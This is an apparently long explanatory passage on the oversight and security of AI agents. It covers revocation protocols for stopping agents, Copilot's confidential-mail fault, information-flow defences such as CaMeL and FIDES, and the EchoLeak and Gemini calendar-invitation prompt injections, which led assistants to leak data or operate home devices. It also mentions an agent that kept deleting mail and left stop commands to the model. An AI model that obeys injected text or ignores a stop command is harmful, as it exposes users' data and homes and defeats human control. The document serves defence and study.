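The program can handle such a button itself. OpenClaw's *slash commands* describes how the Gateway, the program that connects the chat apps to the agent, already handles standalone commands that begin with a slash. But OpenClaw tells users to ask the agent to kill any processes it has left running in the background, so stopping those processes depends on the model again.

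Withdrawing a credential works even if the agent program ignores every command. The mail service refuses the next request, whether the model has overlooked the stop message, misunderstood it or followed a stranger's injected prompt. Yue could have stopped the agent this way without reaching her Mac mini, if she could revoke its access from her phone and it could not restore that access. A service that checks tokens locally would have taken longer to cut the agent off.

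Other programs share OpenClaw's problem. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) found that the stop controls in six widely used agent frameworks did not fully work.

### A booking that goes through after the stop

Killing the processes stopped Yue's agent because it was sending the mail commands from that one computer. An agent that works through several services can leave unfinished jobs with each. In *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) propose a way to confirm that such an agent's authority has ended. They begin with a counterexample, which works as follows in the director's office.

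The director asks her assistant to hire a venue for a meeting with the auditors, at a cost of $3,000. At 9:00 the assistant reserves the venue. It also leaves a message in the queue of the firm's booking program, which runs on a cloud service, telling it to confirm the reservation at 9:10. At 9:05 the auditors postpone, and the director stops the assistant. Within seconds she has three pieces of good news:

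| What she learns at 9:05 | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The task system has acknowledged the cancellation | The system received her request and tried to carry it out | Work that the assistant has handed to other services |
| The authorization server has revoked the assistant's token | Services that check with the server will refuse the token | Operations that a service accepted earlier and will finish without checking the token again |
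| The assistant's process has exited | That process will send nothing more | The message in the queue |

All three reports are true. At 9:10 the booking program reads the message, finds a valid reservation and confirms it with its own credentials, so the firm owes $3,000.

Cancellation is also only a request in the common agent protocols. Under both the tasks extension of the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent, a protocol for passing tasks between agents, the receiving system attempts to stop the task but may not succeed. Zhu and Wang consider this reasonable because remote work may already be irreversible. It is dangerous, however, to treat an acknowledgement of the request as proof that the work has stopped.

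### A worker with two sources of authority

The director could try to solve this by shutting down everything the assistant had started, including the booking program. But the head of finance uses the same program and has authorised it to book a hall for the shareholders. Shutting it down would cancel his booking, even though his authority is still valid.

It would also be wrong to leave the program alone just because somebody still authorises it. The director's cancelled booking would then go ahead under the head of finance's authority, which he gave for a different purpose. Zhu and Wang call this laundering.

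They avoid both mistakes by recording authority for each job separately. The record lists every smallest set of grants that would be sufficient for the job, and marks the set that the job is actually using. A grant here is one person's permission, with a version number. If A is the director's grant, B the head of finance's and C a third manager's, the record might contain:

- {A} and {B}, if either person's permission is enough. A job that is using A can continue after A ends, but only if it switches to B.
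- {A, B}, if the job needs both, as an expensive purchase might. It cannot continue once either grant ends.
- {A} and {B, C}, if the director can approve the job alone and the other two can approve it together. Without A, it needs both B and C.

In general, a job x that depends on a retired grant a may switch to another set of grants W only if

W ∈ Σ(x), a ∉ W, and every grant in W is still current,

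where Σ(x) is the list of sufficient sets for that job. The system has to make a new authorization decision and record the switch, and the job may not change or grow in the process. Until it switches, the job counts as dependent on the old grant, even if another set would have been sufficient.

The shareholders' hall was booked under B from the start, so retiring A does not affect it. The auditors' venue has only A on its list because the head of finance never approved it. The same program handles both bookings, but it has to stop only the auditors' one.

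### From a retired grant to a verdict

Zhu and Wang's protocol has four main steps:

1. A central ledger retires the grant. Nobody can use it any longer to issue new permissions or to pass existing ones on.
2. Every service that can act for the agent installs a block, and from then on refuses any request that depends on the retired grant.
3. The services report what they accepted before their blocks took effect, and a coordinator checks what happened to every message in transit between them.
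4. A verifier reports one of three results: stopped, not stopped or unknown.

The first two steps are separate because no single operation can change the ledger and several companies' services at the same instant. Suppose the ledger retires the director's grant at 9:05:00, but the venue's reservation service does not install its block until 9:05:09. If the service accepts a request at 9:05:06, that request counts as accepted before the block, and the service has to issue a receipt for it. If the request arrives at 9:05:10 instead, the service has to refuse it. Each service compares times only within its own log, so the companies' clocks do not have to agree.

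With the block in place, the booking program still reads its message at 9:10 and tries to confirm the venue. The reservation service refuses because the confirmation depends on the director's retired grant. The service would accept a confirmation for the shareholders' hall a second later.

Messages in transit need a separate check. A mail service may report that it has nothing left to send because it has just sent its last message, while the booking program reports an empty queue because that message has not arrived yet. Both reports are accurate, but neither shows the job that is still active.

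The ledger therefore freezes a list of the outstanding messages when it retires the grant, and each message has its own identifier. If the list contains messages 17, 18 and 19, and the services report outcomes for 17, 18 and 18 again, the total of three is correct but message 19 has no outcome. The coordinator therefore has to find exactly one outcome for each identifier. The message may have expired, been blocked or been accepted by a service, in which case the resulting job must be accounted for separately.

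In the last step, the verifier reports "not stopped" if it finds any job that can still act under the old grant, even if other services have not replied. If it finds no such job but a report is missing, out of date or in conflict with another, it reports "unknown". It reports "stopped" only when every service on the list has supplied complete evidence.

A service's status never changes from "unknown" to "stopped" just because time has passed, so a service that stays unreachable can delay the final result indefinitely. This is inconvenient, but much safer than showing a green tick after a timeout. The director can also see which service has not answered and telephone the company that runs it.

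Even "stopped" means only that the retired grant can no longer authorise anything at the listed services. If the reservation service accepted the booking at 9:05:06, the booking still stands, and somebody would have to cancel it and ask for the money back. Some programs are also still running, since the head of finance's work continues.

### Seventeen tests

Zhu and Wang built a working version of the ledger, the blocks and the verifier, and ran it through 17 cases, each with a specified expected outcome. All 17 matched. Seven cases tested whether an action that the agent had scheduled earlier could still take effect:

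| What the controller did | Runs | What happened to the late action |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelled the task | 2 | Accepted in both |
| Cancelled the task and retired the grant | 1 | Accepted |
| Cancelled, retired the grant and installed the block | 2 | Rejected in both |
| Restarted the ledger after installing the block | 1 | Rejected |
| Tried the action from a process that had read the ledger before the grant ended | 1 | Rejected |

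In the first five runs, a separate worker process scheduled the action before the controller did anything. The controller then sent a cancellation and waited for the acknowledgement. After that, the worker tried to carry out the action anyway. The order of events was the same each time, so the block caused the difference in outcome.

The most useful result is the single run in the second row, where the grant had already been retired in the ledger but the action still went through because the service that carried it out had no block. A company that withdraws an agent's authority in its own central system may therefore also need a block at the services that carry out the agent's actions.

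The last row tests Saltzer's problem of outdated stored decisions. The process had loaded the ledger while the grant was valid. It had to read the ledger again before acting, and the second read showed that the grant had ended.

The other ten cases covered the rest of the protocol. One job switched from A to the current version of B and continued. Another needed both A and B, presented only B, and failed. The verifier reported "unknown" when a service gave no evidence or had no confirmed block, and "not stopped" when a job was still open or a message was unaccounted for.

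A separately written checker agreed with the result in all 17 cases. It also rejected all 44 records that Zhu and Wang had falsified to test it. They had recalculated the checksums after each change, so the checksums still matched and the checker had to find the error in the events themselves, such as a message sent after the list was frozen.

Passing 17 out of 17 cases is a good result for a first implementation. Like the tests a programmer runs before releasing software, these cases show that the design can work as intended. They cannot show how often it would work in a company, because the researchers designed both the protocol and the cases, and the program is meant to give the same result every time.

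### Real services and missing evidence

Zhu and Wang used no real provider in their tests. The late actions were harmless records on the researchers' own system, which sent no mail and made no payments. They also did not test what happens when someone revokes a token or the agent's process exits. They argue only from the definitions that neither is enough, though the queued booking makes that argument convincing.

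They also prove that the verifier never wrongly reports "stopped" if certain assumptions hold. Two of these would be hard to meet in practice. The list must include every service through which the retired grant could act, and each service must check every relevant action and report truthfully. PocketOS would have had trouble meeting the first, because the token that its agent found carried Crane's own authority, and retiring a grant made to the agent would not have blocked it.

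Zhu and Wang prove that no verifier can do better than "unknown" for a service that offers neither a list of its pending work nor a way to block it. They argue that a service with nothing left to do can look the same from outside as one holding a delayed job that will act tomorrow, so a verifier must give the same answer for both. "Stopped" would be wrong for the second service, so a verifier that avoids this error cannot confirm that the first has stopped.

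A firm that tried the protocol today would probably see "unknown" often, because its suppliers would first have to add the blocks and receipts. It could still use the main idea when choosing suppliers. Before connecting an agent to a booking service, the director can ask whether the service checks permission again when it runs a queued job, whether she can see the queue, and whether she can block one agent's jobs without closing the firm's account. If the answer to all three is no, she should not let the agent schedule anything there that she might later need to stop.

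### Credentials that expire unless someone renews them

Revocation requires somebody to send an instruction and a service to receive it. A credential that expires unless renewed needs neither, because access ends when renewal stops. Computer scientists have used the idea for decades. Zhu and Wang cite 1989 work by Cary Gray and David Cheriton on leases, which give a program a right for a fixed time. They also cite a 2026 design by Saurabh Deochake that ties the credentials of a group of agents to a regular signal, or heartbeat.

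A credential that expires unless its issuer renews it protects against an agent that nobody can reach, which an ordinary stop command does not. But the credential also expires if a network fault keeps the agent from requesting renewal. A shorter lifetime therefore stops a runaway agent sooner but makes it more likely that a fault will stop an agent whose work is needed.

Suppose a credential has lifetime L and the agent renews it whenever half of that time has passed. At any moment the credential has between L/2 and L left, so a runaway agent keeps its access for that long if the issuer refuses further renewals. If the network fails instead, and the agent keeps trying to renew, a fault shorter than L/2 never interrupts its work and a fault longer than L always does. The table assumes, for illustration, that a runaway agent deletes 50 messages a minute.

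| Lifetime | Access after the issuer refuses renewal | Messages deleted in that time | Network fault that never interrupts work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 1 to 2 minutes | 50 to 100 | Under 1 minute |
| 10 minutes | 5 to 10 minutes | 250 to 500 | Under 5 minutes |
| 1 hour | 30 to 60 minutes | 1,500 to 3,000 | Under 30 minutes |

The right lifetime for a credential depends on what happens when the agent stops. If the assistant is tidying the director's mailbox, a half-hour interruption does almost no harm, so a two-minute lifetime is sensible. If it forwards emergency calls to an engineer, a 40-minute fault with a ten-minute credential would leave callers without help for 30 to 35 minutes. An agent that does both jobs should have a separate credential for each, with a short lifetime for deleting mail and a longer one for forwarding calls.

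The worst case is an agent that repairs the network, because the fault it was supposed to fix would also make it lose its credential. Facebook's engineers had a similar problem in 2021, when a network outage disabled internal tools they needed to repair it. An attacker could also stop the agent by cutting its connection to the issuer, without stealing anything.

A credential can also expire halfway through a job. An agent that moves records between two systems should therefore copy them, check the copies and only then delete the originals. If its credential expires before it finishes, the firm has some duplicates to clean up, whereas deleting the originals first could lose the records.

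Combining expiry with revocation makes sense. While the network is working, the director can revoke the credential to end access quickly, and expiry limits the damage if her instruction does not arrive. Neither cancels the booking for 9:10, because the queued message does not need the assistant's credential. Zhu and Wang therefore accept expiry as evidence of a stop only if the service has a reliable clock and the expiry also covers work derived from the credential.

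Renewal also has to depend on more than a working connection. Yue's agent was running normally while it cleared her inbox, so a system that checked only the connection would have kept renewing its credential. A person, or a program outside the agent that monitors its actions, should decide whether to renew it.

Limiting the number of deletions would work better than limiting the time in which an agent can make them. The mail service, or a broker in front of it, could let the agent delete 20 messages and require the owner's approval before the next 20. At 50 messages a minute, a runaway agent would have to stop after 24 seconds. The owner could then check those 20 messages in the trash, and she would not have to run to her computer to stop the agent.

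## Microsoft 365 Copilot: keeping confidential mail from an assistant

An assistant that can read mail but not delete it can still disclose its contents. Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant built into Outlook, Word, Teams and Microsoft's other office software. Customers pay for about 15 million seats, according to Office 365 IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026). In early 2026 a programming error, with no attacker involved, caused Copilot to summarise mail marked confidential, although companies had set a policy against it. The year before, researchers had shown that an outside attacker could make Copilot disclose internal data by sending a message.

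### How Copilot finds its material

When an employee asks Copilot a question, software searches the company's mail, documents, chats and calendars for relevant passages and puts them into the model's context window with the question. The model writes its answer from that material. The search runs with the employee's permissions through Microsoft Graph, the interface to a company's Microsoft 365 data. According to Microsoft, it returns only items that the employee has permission to view.

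This avoids one form of Hardy's confused deputy problem, because Copilot has no broader authority of its own that a trainee could use to read the director's contracts. But Copilot inherits every mistake in the company's permissions. If someone has shared the contracts with the whole firm, the trainee's Copilot can find them.

The University of Agder in Norway made this kind of mistake long before its staff could have used an AI assistant to find the files. The European Data Protection Board's notice *Norwegian SA issues administrative fine to the University of Agder* describes open Teams folders containing documents with personal data on about 16,000 people, including national identity numbers, special exam arrangements and a list of refugees from Ukraine. Employees who did not need the documents could find them by searching. An employee noticed the problem only in February 2024, though the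 folders had been open since August 2018. Norway's data protection authority fined the university about €12,700.

The notice doesn't mention AI, but it shows how long an over-shared folder can go unnoticed when people have to search for it. An assistant makes such material much easier to find, so many more people are likely to come across it even though the permissions haven't changed. Someone who asks which students get extra time in exams could receive a list without knowing that the folder exists.

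The proper remedy is to correct the permissions. As a stopgap, Microsoft offers Restricted Content Discovery, a setting that hides chosen SharePoint sites (shared document stores) from Copilot. It helps a company that has thousands of folders to check, but it doesn't change which employees can open the files directly.

### Labels, encryption and the Copilot policy

Permissions alone cannot let a director read a message while keeping it from her assistant. Companies use sensitivity labels for this, which are tags such as "Internal" or "Confidential" attached to a message or file. A label can just inform people, or it can also encrypt the item and limit what they may do with it.

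Encryption can allow someone to view an item without allowing them to copy its text. Microsoft explains that Copilot will summarise an encrypted item only if the user has the right to copy text from it, called EXTRACT. If a colleague sends the director a message that she may view but not copy, Copilot can give her a link to it but not a summary. This protects mail she receives better than mail she writes, because the person who encrypts an item always has all usage rights to it, including EXTRACT.

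A company can also exclude labelled items, encrypted or not, with a data loss prevention (DLP) policy, a rule that software applies to content with certain features. A typical rule bars Copilot from processing anything labelled "Confidential". An excluded item may still appear in an answer's citations, but Copilot should not use its contents.

Office 365 IT Pros tested the rule with a confidential message about an invented "Project Bunny". Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but could not disclose the contents. This reply reveals that the message exists, which does little harm if the person asking could open the message anyway, but could matter if they passed the answer on.

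Microsoft says that the policy covers only email sent since 1 January 2025, and that it does not cover calendar invitations or scan files that users upload with a prompt. A change to the policy can take four hours to reach Copilot, so Copilot may answer a few questions before a rule written during an emergency takes effect.

### The fault of early 2026

On 3 February 2026, Microsoft told customers in advisory CW1226324 that Copilot Chat was "improperly summarizing email messages". Microsoft attributed the problem to a code error that let Copilot use items in the Sent Items and Drafts folders despite their confidential labels. Other folders appeared to be unaffected.

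The fault had existed for at least 13 days by then, since Office 365 IT Pros reports that customers first complained on 21 January. The Stack's *28 days later copilot is probably not ingesting confidential email anymore* notes that Microsoft later gave this date as the start of the problem, but did not explain whether that was when a faulty update was released or only when the first complaint arrived. If the error had been there since the protection for labelled email was introduced, the fault could be several months older, because Microsoft had planned to make that protection generally available in August 2025.

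Microsoft began deploying a fix within three hours of logging the fault, according to The Stack, but on 19 February the fix had still not reached every customer. Microsoft then expected to finish by its next update, on 24 February. It later said it had deployed the fix worldwide for enterprise customers.

No one has reported a leak to an outsider or to an unauthorised colleague. Microsoft said that users had written the affected messages themselves, and that nobody gained access to information they weren't already authorised to see. This is a good reason to think the harm was small. But Microsoft did not answer when The Stack asked whether data had left any organisation or crossed boundaries within one. A user could also have pasted a summary into a message to someone else, assuming the policy had kept confidential material out of it.

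Microsoft also said that its "data protection policies remained intact". The policies customers had written may not have changed, but Copilot was not applying them to two folders. Tony Redmond, who runs Office 365 IT Pros, points out that confidential messages routinely end up in Sent Items, so testing that folder before release should have been easy. A company can test this itself by putting a harmless labelled message in each folder and asking Copilot about it every week.

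### EchoLeak

Aim Security, a security company, gave the name EchoLeak to a vulnerability in Copilot, recorded as CVE-2025-32711. Aim told Microsoft about it in January 2025, according to *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Willison, 2025), and both companies published details on 11 June.

EchoLeak was a prompt injection attack, in which a model follows instructions hidden in material it reads. An outsider could email such instructions to an employee, who did not have to open the message. If the employee later asked Copilot a question on a related subject, its search could retrieve the email along with internal material, and Copilot could then send some of that material to the outsider. SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that the attack got past several controls on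 links and outside connections, as well as a classifier meant to detect injections.

Microsoft rated the vulnerability 9.3 out of 10. The US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, partly because its score counted only damage within the vulnerable product (GCVE, 2025). Even the lower score is high, because an attacker needed no account and the victim only had to use Copilot normally.

Microsoft fixed the problem on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025) reported no evidence of malicious use, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded "Exploitation: none" three days after disclosure. This is reassuring but doesn't prove that nobody used the flaw in the months before the fix.

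### Three gates

A company can control an assistant's access to information at three gates. The reading gate determines which items the assistant may retrieve for a user. The context gate determines which of those items may enter the model's context window, and the output gate determines where the results may go.

| Gate | Example of a control | Fault of early 2026 | EchoLeak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | The user's permissions | Worked, since users could open their own mail | Worked, since the user could open both the email and the internal material |
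| Context | The DLP policy; a classifier for injections | Failed: labelled mail entered | Failed: an outsider's instructions entered alongside internal data |
| Output | Limits on recipients and outside connections | No failure reported | Failed: internal data could reach an outsider |

The context gate should have kept out text that was too secret for the model in the 2026 case and text that was too untrustworthy in EchoLeak. A label such as "Confidential" doesn't help keep out untrustworthy text, because attackers won't mark their own emails as malicious.

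The output gate was a more promising place to stop EchoLeak than the context gate, where a classifier has to recognise every way of phrasing an injection. An output gate only has to establish that internal material is going to an external destination, but it must cover every route out, including connections that a program makes automatically while displaying an answer.

Willison describes the general pattern as a "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out. Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of data theft. In a later notice, Microsoft mentions policies that stop Copilot from using external email, which removes much of the malicious text. But under such a policy, sales staff could no longer ask Copilot about emails from customers.

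### Why telling a model to keep a secret is not a gate

Instructing the model not to reveal confidential text in its context window may prevent some careless disclosures. But like the safety rules at PocketOS, the instruction is only advice to the model, and an outsider may write text that tells it to do the opposite.

A model can also disclose a secret without repeating it. Suppose the director's assistant knows an employee's salary, which is a whole number of dollars below one million. A colleague asks whether it is above 500,000, then halves the remaining range with each further question. Twenty answers of "yes" or "no" distinguish

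2²⁰ = 1,048,576

possibilities, which is enough to find the exact figure. A filter that searches the assistant's answers for the salary would find nothing to block.

With a gate, ordinary software decides what the model can see, and the model cannot change that decision. If the salary never enters the context window, no conversation can extract it. If the assistant needs the salary for a calculation, the software has to treat every answer that depends on it as confidential, even a single "yes".

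### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow control attaches labels to data and carries them through each step of a computation. The label on a result depends on the labels of everything that went into it.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe may read one document, and Ben, Chloe and Dev may read another. Ben asks the assistant for a summary of both. Let R(x) be the set of people who may read x. The summary s of documents d₁ and d₂ gets the label

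R(s) = R(d₁) ∩ R(d₂) = {Ana, Ben, Chloe} ∩ {Ben, Chloe, Dev} = {Ben, Chloe}.

The summary could contain something from either document, so Ana, who isn't allowed to read the second, and Dev, who isn't allowed to read the first, can't read it. The assistant may give it to Ben or Chloe. Before any delivery, the software checks that every recipient is in R(s).

The rule is reliable because nobody has to judge which sentences came from which document, but it is also strict. Even if the summary contains nothing from the second document, Ana cannot have it unless the software can show that the text didn't depend on that document.

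Checking Ben's permissions when he asks is therefore not enough if other people will see the answer. Microsoft says that Channel Agent, its assistant for group channels in Teams, checks the permissions of the person asking but not of everyone in the channel, so it may summarise a file that some members cannot open. The agent warns the person who asks, and administrators can turn it off. If Ben asked for his summary in a channel with all four colleagues, Ana and Dev could read it.

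Copilot itself has only a simpler rule for carrying labels over to new data. According to Microsoft, a document that Copilot creates from several labelled files inherits the label with the highest priority. This works if the labels form a single scale, so that everyone cleared for "Highly Confidential" is also cleared for "Confidential".

Inheriting the higher-priority label can expose content to the wrong people when labels stand for different groups. Suppose one document is labeled "Board", which admits Ana, Ben and Chloe, and another has the lower-priority label "Project", which admits Ben, Chloe and Dev. A document that Ben creates from both would inherit "Board", so Ana could read material from the "Project" document, which she can't open. Admitting only the people allowed by both labels would exclude her. This example is an inference from Microsoft's description, but a company that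 gives teams their own labels should test for it.

Labels can also record trust. The assistant might mark the director's request as trusted and an outsider's email as untrusted, and a result that depends on both would be untrusted. Security researchers call this an integrity label, while the list of permitted readers is a confidentiality label. With both labels, the output gate can check before a message goes out that the recipient is allowed to read the contents and that the choice of recipient did not depend on untrusted text.

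In a case like EchoLeak, the first check would be enough. The outsider is not permitted to read the internal material, so the software blocks it from being sent, even if the email has led the model to try sending it.

### When a person may lift a label

Labels become stricter as data is combined, so work would soon stop if nobody could relax them. Zhou and Zhang distinguish two kinds of exception: declassification, which releases restricted data to someone new as the policy permits, and endorsement, which allows less trusted data to influence a protected decision.

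Suppose Ben wants to send his summary to Ana. She is already allowed to read the first document, so he needs approval only for the second. The person in charge of the second document can approve the release if they have authority to share that document. Being able to read the document does not entitle Ben to approve the release himself. To send the summary to a stranger, he would need approval for both documents.

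The approval should follow the same rules as the director's approval for the records room door and cover only this text and this recipient. The approver has to see the summary itself, because the assistant's description of it could leave out the confidential part.

Endorsement requires a different judgment, about whether data is reliable. If a supplier emails a new bank account number, an accountant can check it by phoning the supplier on a known phone number. She can then endorse the account number as reliable, but this doesn't authorise a payment. Prudentia, one of the systems Zhou and Zhang survey, keeps permission to trust data separate from approval to act on it.

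Some releases are safe enough to approve in advance. For example, the owner of a salary file might allow the assistant to publish the average for a department of at least 20 people. The rule would also have to limit repeated requests, because comparing the averages from before and after one person leaves can reveal that person's salary.

In Microsoft's system, the user who creates a document can always replace an inherited label, and can remove it unless the company requires every document to have one. This lets users correct a wrong label, but it also lets an employee in a hurry overrule the owner of the source document.

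### CaMeL: choosing the steps before reading the data

Two research systems from 2025 apply information-flow control to AI agents. The first, CaMeL, comes from researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere. Zhou and Zhang summarize its central idea as separating planning from data processing. A program called an interpreter carries out the plan, records which values depend on which others, and checks the policy whenever the plan uses a tool.

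Suppose the director asks her assistant to find the date of the auditors' visit in their latest email and send it to Chloe. An assistant built like CaMeL would work as follows:

1. A planning model reads the director's request but not the email. It writes a short program with three steps: fetch the latest email from the auditors, extract a date from it, and send that date to Chloe.
2. The interpreter fetches the email and labels it with its source and its permitted readers.
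3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns a date. The interpreter rejects anything that is not in the form of a date.
4. The interpreter records that the date came from the email, so the date has the same restrictions.
5. Before sending, the interpreter checks that Chloe may read the date and that her address came from a trusted source. If either check fails, it refuses or asks the director.

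If the email also contains an instruction to forward last month's invoices to an outside address, that instruction never reaches the planning model, so the program contains no step that fetches or forwards invoices. The second model receives the instruction but has no tool to carry it out and can return only a date.

The email can still do some damage by giving the wrong date, because CaMeL's separation protects the choice of actions but doesn't check whether what the auditors wrote is true. A false meeting date may be harmless, but a false account number in a payment would not be, so the policy has to treat some values from untrusted sources more strictly than others.

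The larger drawback is that the planning model must plan the steps without seeing the data. If the director says "Deal with whatever the auditors need", the steps depend on what the auditors wrote. The planning model can write a program that requires her approval for each request, but she then does much of the work she wanted to delegate.

### FIDES: tracking labels while the agent works

FIDES, a system by researchers at Microsoft, keeps the usual agent cycle of taking a step, looking at the result and choosing the next step. Zhou and Zhang describe how trusted code around each tool labels the results for confidentiality and integrity, and how the system tracks those labels throughout the cycle. FIDES also lets the agent inspect data selectively, so an untrusted message does not have to enter the planning model's context as soon as a tool fetches it.

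With the director's request, the process might run like this:

1. The planning model calls the mail tool to fetch the auditors' latest email.
2. The code around the tool labels the email as untrusted and lists who may read it. It stores the text outside the planning model's context and gives the model a placeholder.
3. The planning model asks an isolated model to extract the date. The answer receives the email's labels and can stay behind a placeholder too.
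4. The planning model asks to send the contents of that placeholder to Chloe.
5. Software outside the model compares the labels with the policy and either sends the message or refuses.

The planning model can request the full text of the email if it needs it. But the email may then influence every later decision the model makes, so the system has to treat those decisions as untrusted too. The policy might still let the assistant look up a calendar entry but require approval before it sends anything outside the firm.

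| | CaMeL | FIDES |
|---|---|---|
| When the agent chooses its steps | Before it reads the data | As it works |
| How untrusted text is kept from steering it | A separate model processes the text | Placeholders hide the text until the agent needs to inspect it |
| What happens at a tool call | The interpreter checks the sources and readers of each value | The system checks the tracked labels against the policy |
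| Where it is likely to struggle | Tasks whose steps depend on what a message says | Tasks that require close reading of untrusted text before an important action |

FIDES should suit open-ended work better, because its agent can change its plan after seeing a result. CaMeL writes its plan before any outsider's text can affect it, so the plan is easier to review in advance.

### Measured resistance and guarantees

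Both designs are meant to provide a stronger kind of protection than training a model to resist injections. Suppose a company tests an ordinary assistant with 100 injected emails, and it ignores them all. If the true success rate of such emails were 3%, the chance of this result would be

0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.048,

or about one in 21. The test therefore makes a rate much above 3% unlikely, but a rate of 2% would still let through about 20 of the next 1,000. An attacker who knows about the test can also write an email unlike any of the 100.

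Zhou and Zhang therefore want evaluations to examine which unauthorised effects remain possible, as well as how the agent behaved. An assistant that passed all 100 tests may still have been able to mail the invoices to anyone. Evaluations also need to count the useful tasks an assistant completes, because it could avoid every leak by refusing every request.

The strongest guarantee is noninterference, which means that changing the contents of a confidential file, with everything else the same, never changes the messages Dev can see. Those messages therefore reveal nothing about the file's contents. LLMbda, another system in Zhou and Zhang's survey, has machine-checked proofs of properties of this kind for conversations and for model-generated code.

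Such a proof applies only to the mathematical model of the system. As the fault of early 2026 showed, a rule that excludes every confidential message gives no protection in a folder where the code fails to apply it.

### Wrong and missing labels

An information-flow system can apply its rules correctly and still leak data if the labels are wrong. Suppose someone mistakenly marks the second document in Ben's example as readable by everyone. The summary's label becomes {Ana, Ben, Chloe}, so the software delivers the summary to Ana without an error.

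Labels can also go missing at the edges of a system. Microsoft lists several places where this happens with Copilot:

- A label on a Teams group or SharePoint site does not pass to the items inside it. Copilot can summarise messages from a channel in a "Confidential" team without showing that label.
- A label on a meeting invitation covers the text but not the date or the list of people invited. A question about who is meeting on Monday can therefore return unlabelled information about a confidential meeting.
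- Copilot Chat does not recognise labels on data that it receives through plugins and other connections to outside sources.

Having a model assign the labels would save work, but its mistakes would again affect what the gate allows. SafeFlow, also in the survey, uses a model to annotate risks and then applies fixed rules to the annotations. If the model labels an outsider's email harmless, the rules will treat it as harmless. Labels based on facts software can check directly, such as the sender's domain or a file's list of readers, are cruder but harder to manipulate.

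The safest default for unlabelled data is the strictest label that still allows the work to continue. Copilot sometimes follows this principle. If a new document can't inherit the label it should, for instance because the user isn't allowed to apply it, Copilot doesn't add the text.

### Labels that spread to everything

Correct labels can cause the opposite problem by spreading until hardly anyone may read the results. If Ben adds a third document that only Ben and Dev may read, only Ben may read the summary. If he adds a fourth that only Chloe may read, no one may read all four documents, so the assistant can't deliver the summary to anyone.

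Take a firm of 50 people in which each person may read each document with a probability of 80%, independently. The expected number who may read a summary of k documents is

50 × 0.8ᵏ.

| Documents used | Expected number of readers |
|---|---|
| 1 | 40 |
| 5 | 16.4 |
| 10 | 5.4 |
| 20 | 0.6 |

Real permissions overlap more than this because the same teams tend to have access to the same files, so the number would usually fall more slowly. But an assistant may search hundreds of documents to answer one question. If the software counts every document the assistant looked at, even a harmless answer, such as a lunch menu, could be restricted to the board.

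Confidential labels spread most when the whole conversation has a single label. After the director asks about one confidential contract, everything the assistant writes in that conversation is labeled confidential. Tracking individual values, as CaMeL does, lets the date of a visit keep a less restrictive label than the contract beside it. Starting a new conversation clears the context, but the software then needs a record of what it has already disclosed. GAAP, another surveyed system, keeps a history of disclosures across tasks so that a person cannot collect a secret in small pieces.

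### Lost usefulness

People will look for a way around labels that keep them from getting their work done. They may mark everything "Internal" so the assistant can use it, approve every exception, or paste the text into another AI tool. A strict system could then make the company less safe than a moderate one.

Some newer systems therefore look for another way to finish a task when a label blocks it. Prudentia takes the labels into account while planning, to avoid steps that will need approval. If Ben asks for a report that Ana can read, it could start with the documents Ana may see, instead of using every document and producing a report it cannot deliver. APPA checks each proposed tool call and can continue the work in an isolated branch, where restricted data cannot affect the rest of the task.

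A small firm can apply the same idea without new software. The director could use one assistant that reads outside email but has no access to internal files, and another that reads internal files but cannot read outside email or send anything outside the firm. When a task needs both, she can copy the relevant sentence across herself. This is less convenient, but an email like the one in EchoLeak would reach only the assistant without access to internal files.

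## Gemini and the calendar invitation: an assistant that controls a home

A trick similar to EchoLeak, which used an email to make an assistant disclose data, can make an assistant operate a building. Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, hid instructions in the titles of calendar invitations and got Google's Gemini assistant to open the windows, start the boiler and switch the lights in an apartment. They used only their own accounts and premises.

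### How an invitation reached the windows

Gemini has a main model that plans the work and several agents that carry it out, including one for the calendar and one for home devices. Only the main model can start an agent, and the agents don't share their working context. Google intended these limits to stop one misled agent from triggering another. But the main model has to read what the agents report back.

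In the experiments, the homeowner asked Gemini about upcoming events. The calendar agent read out the titles, and the hidden instruction reached the main model along with them. The main model did not act on the instruction until the homeowner thanked Gemini. It then called the home agent, which operated the device even though the homeowner had not asked for that.

An attacker needed only the victim's email address and a way to get an invitation into the calendar. Google Calendar can automatically add invitations from everyone or only from known senders. The stricter setting wouldn't stop a former partner or a colleague.

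The study covers 14 attack scenarios, three of them involving home devices. Others include deleting appointments, leaking email and streaming video from the victim's phone. Nassi and colleagues say they demonstrated all 14, but the paper describes experiments for only 11, including the three device attacks. It extrapolates the phishing and computer worm scenarios from other results, and for disinformation it relies on someone else's earlier demonstration.

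### The risk ratings

Nassi and colleagues adapted a method from the car industry that combines the impact of an attack with its likelihood. Likelihood is the average of six scores from 0 to 3, and higher scores mean an easier attack. The device attacks score 3 for equipment (a laptop is enough), 2 for expertise, 3 for opportunity, 2 for the knowledge required, 3 for preparation time and 2 for what the victim has to do:

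(3 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 3 + 2) / 6 = 2.5.

A score of 2.4 or higher counts as "very likely". The score describes how easy the attack is, not how often anyone tries it.

| Action | Impact on safety | Impact on privacy | Risk | Estimated risk with defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening the windows | Severe | Critical | Critical | Medium |
| Starting the boiler | Moderate | Negligible | High | Low |
| Switching the lights | Moderate | Negligible | High | Low |

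Nassi and colleagues rate the windows critical because someone could photograph the resident through them. The risk of burglary alone would have led to the next rating down, "very high". They report rating 73% of all the threats in the study high or worse, but those ratings apply to 10 of the 14 threats they list, or 71%.

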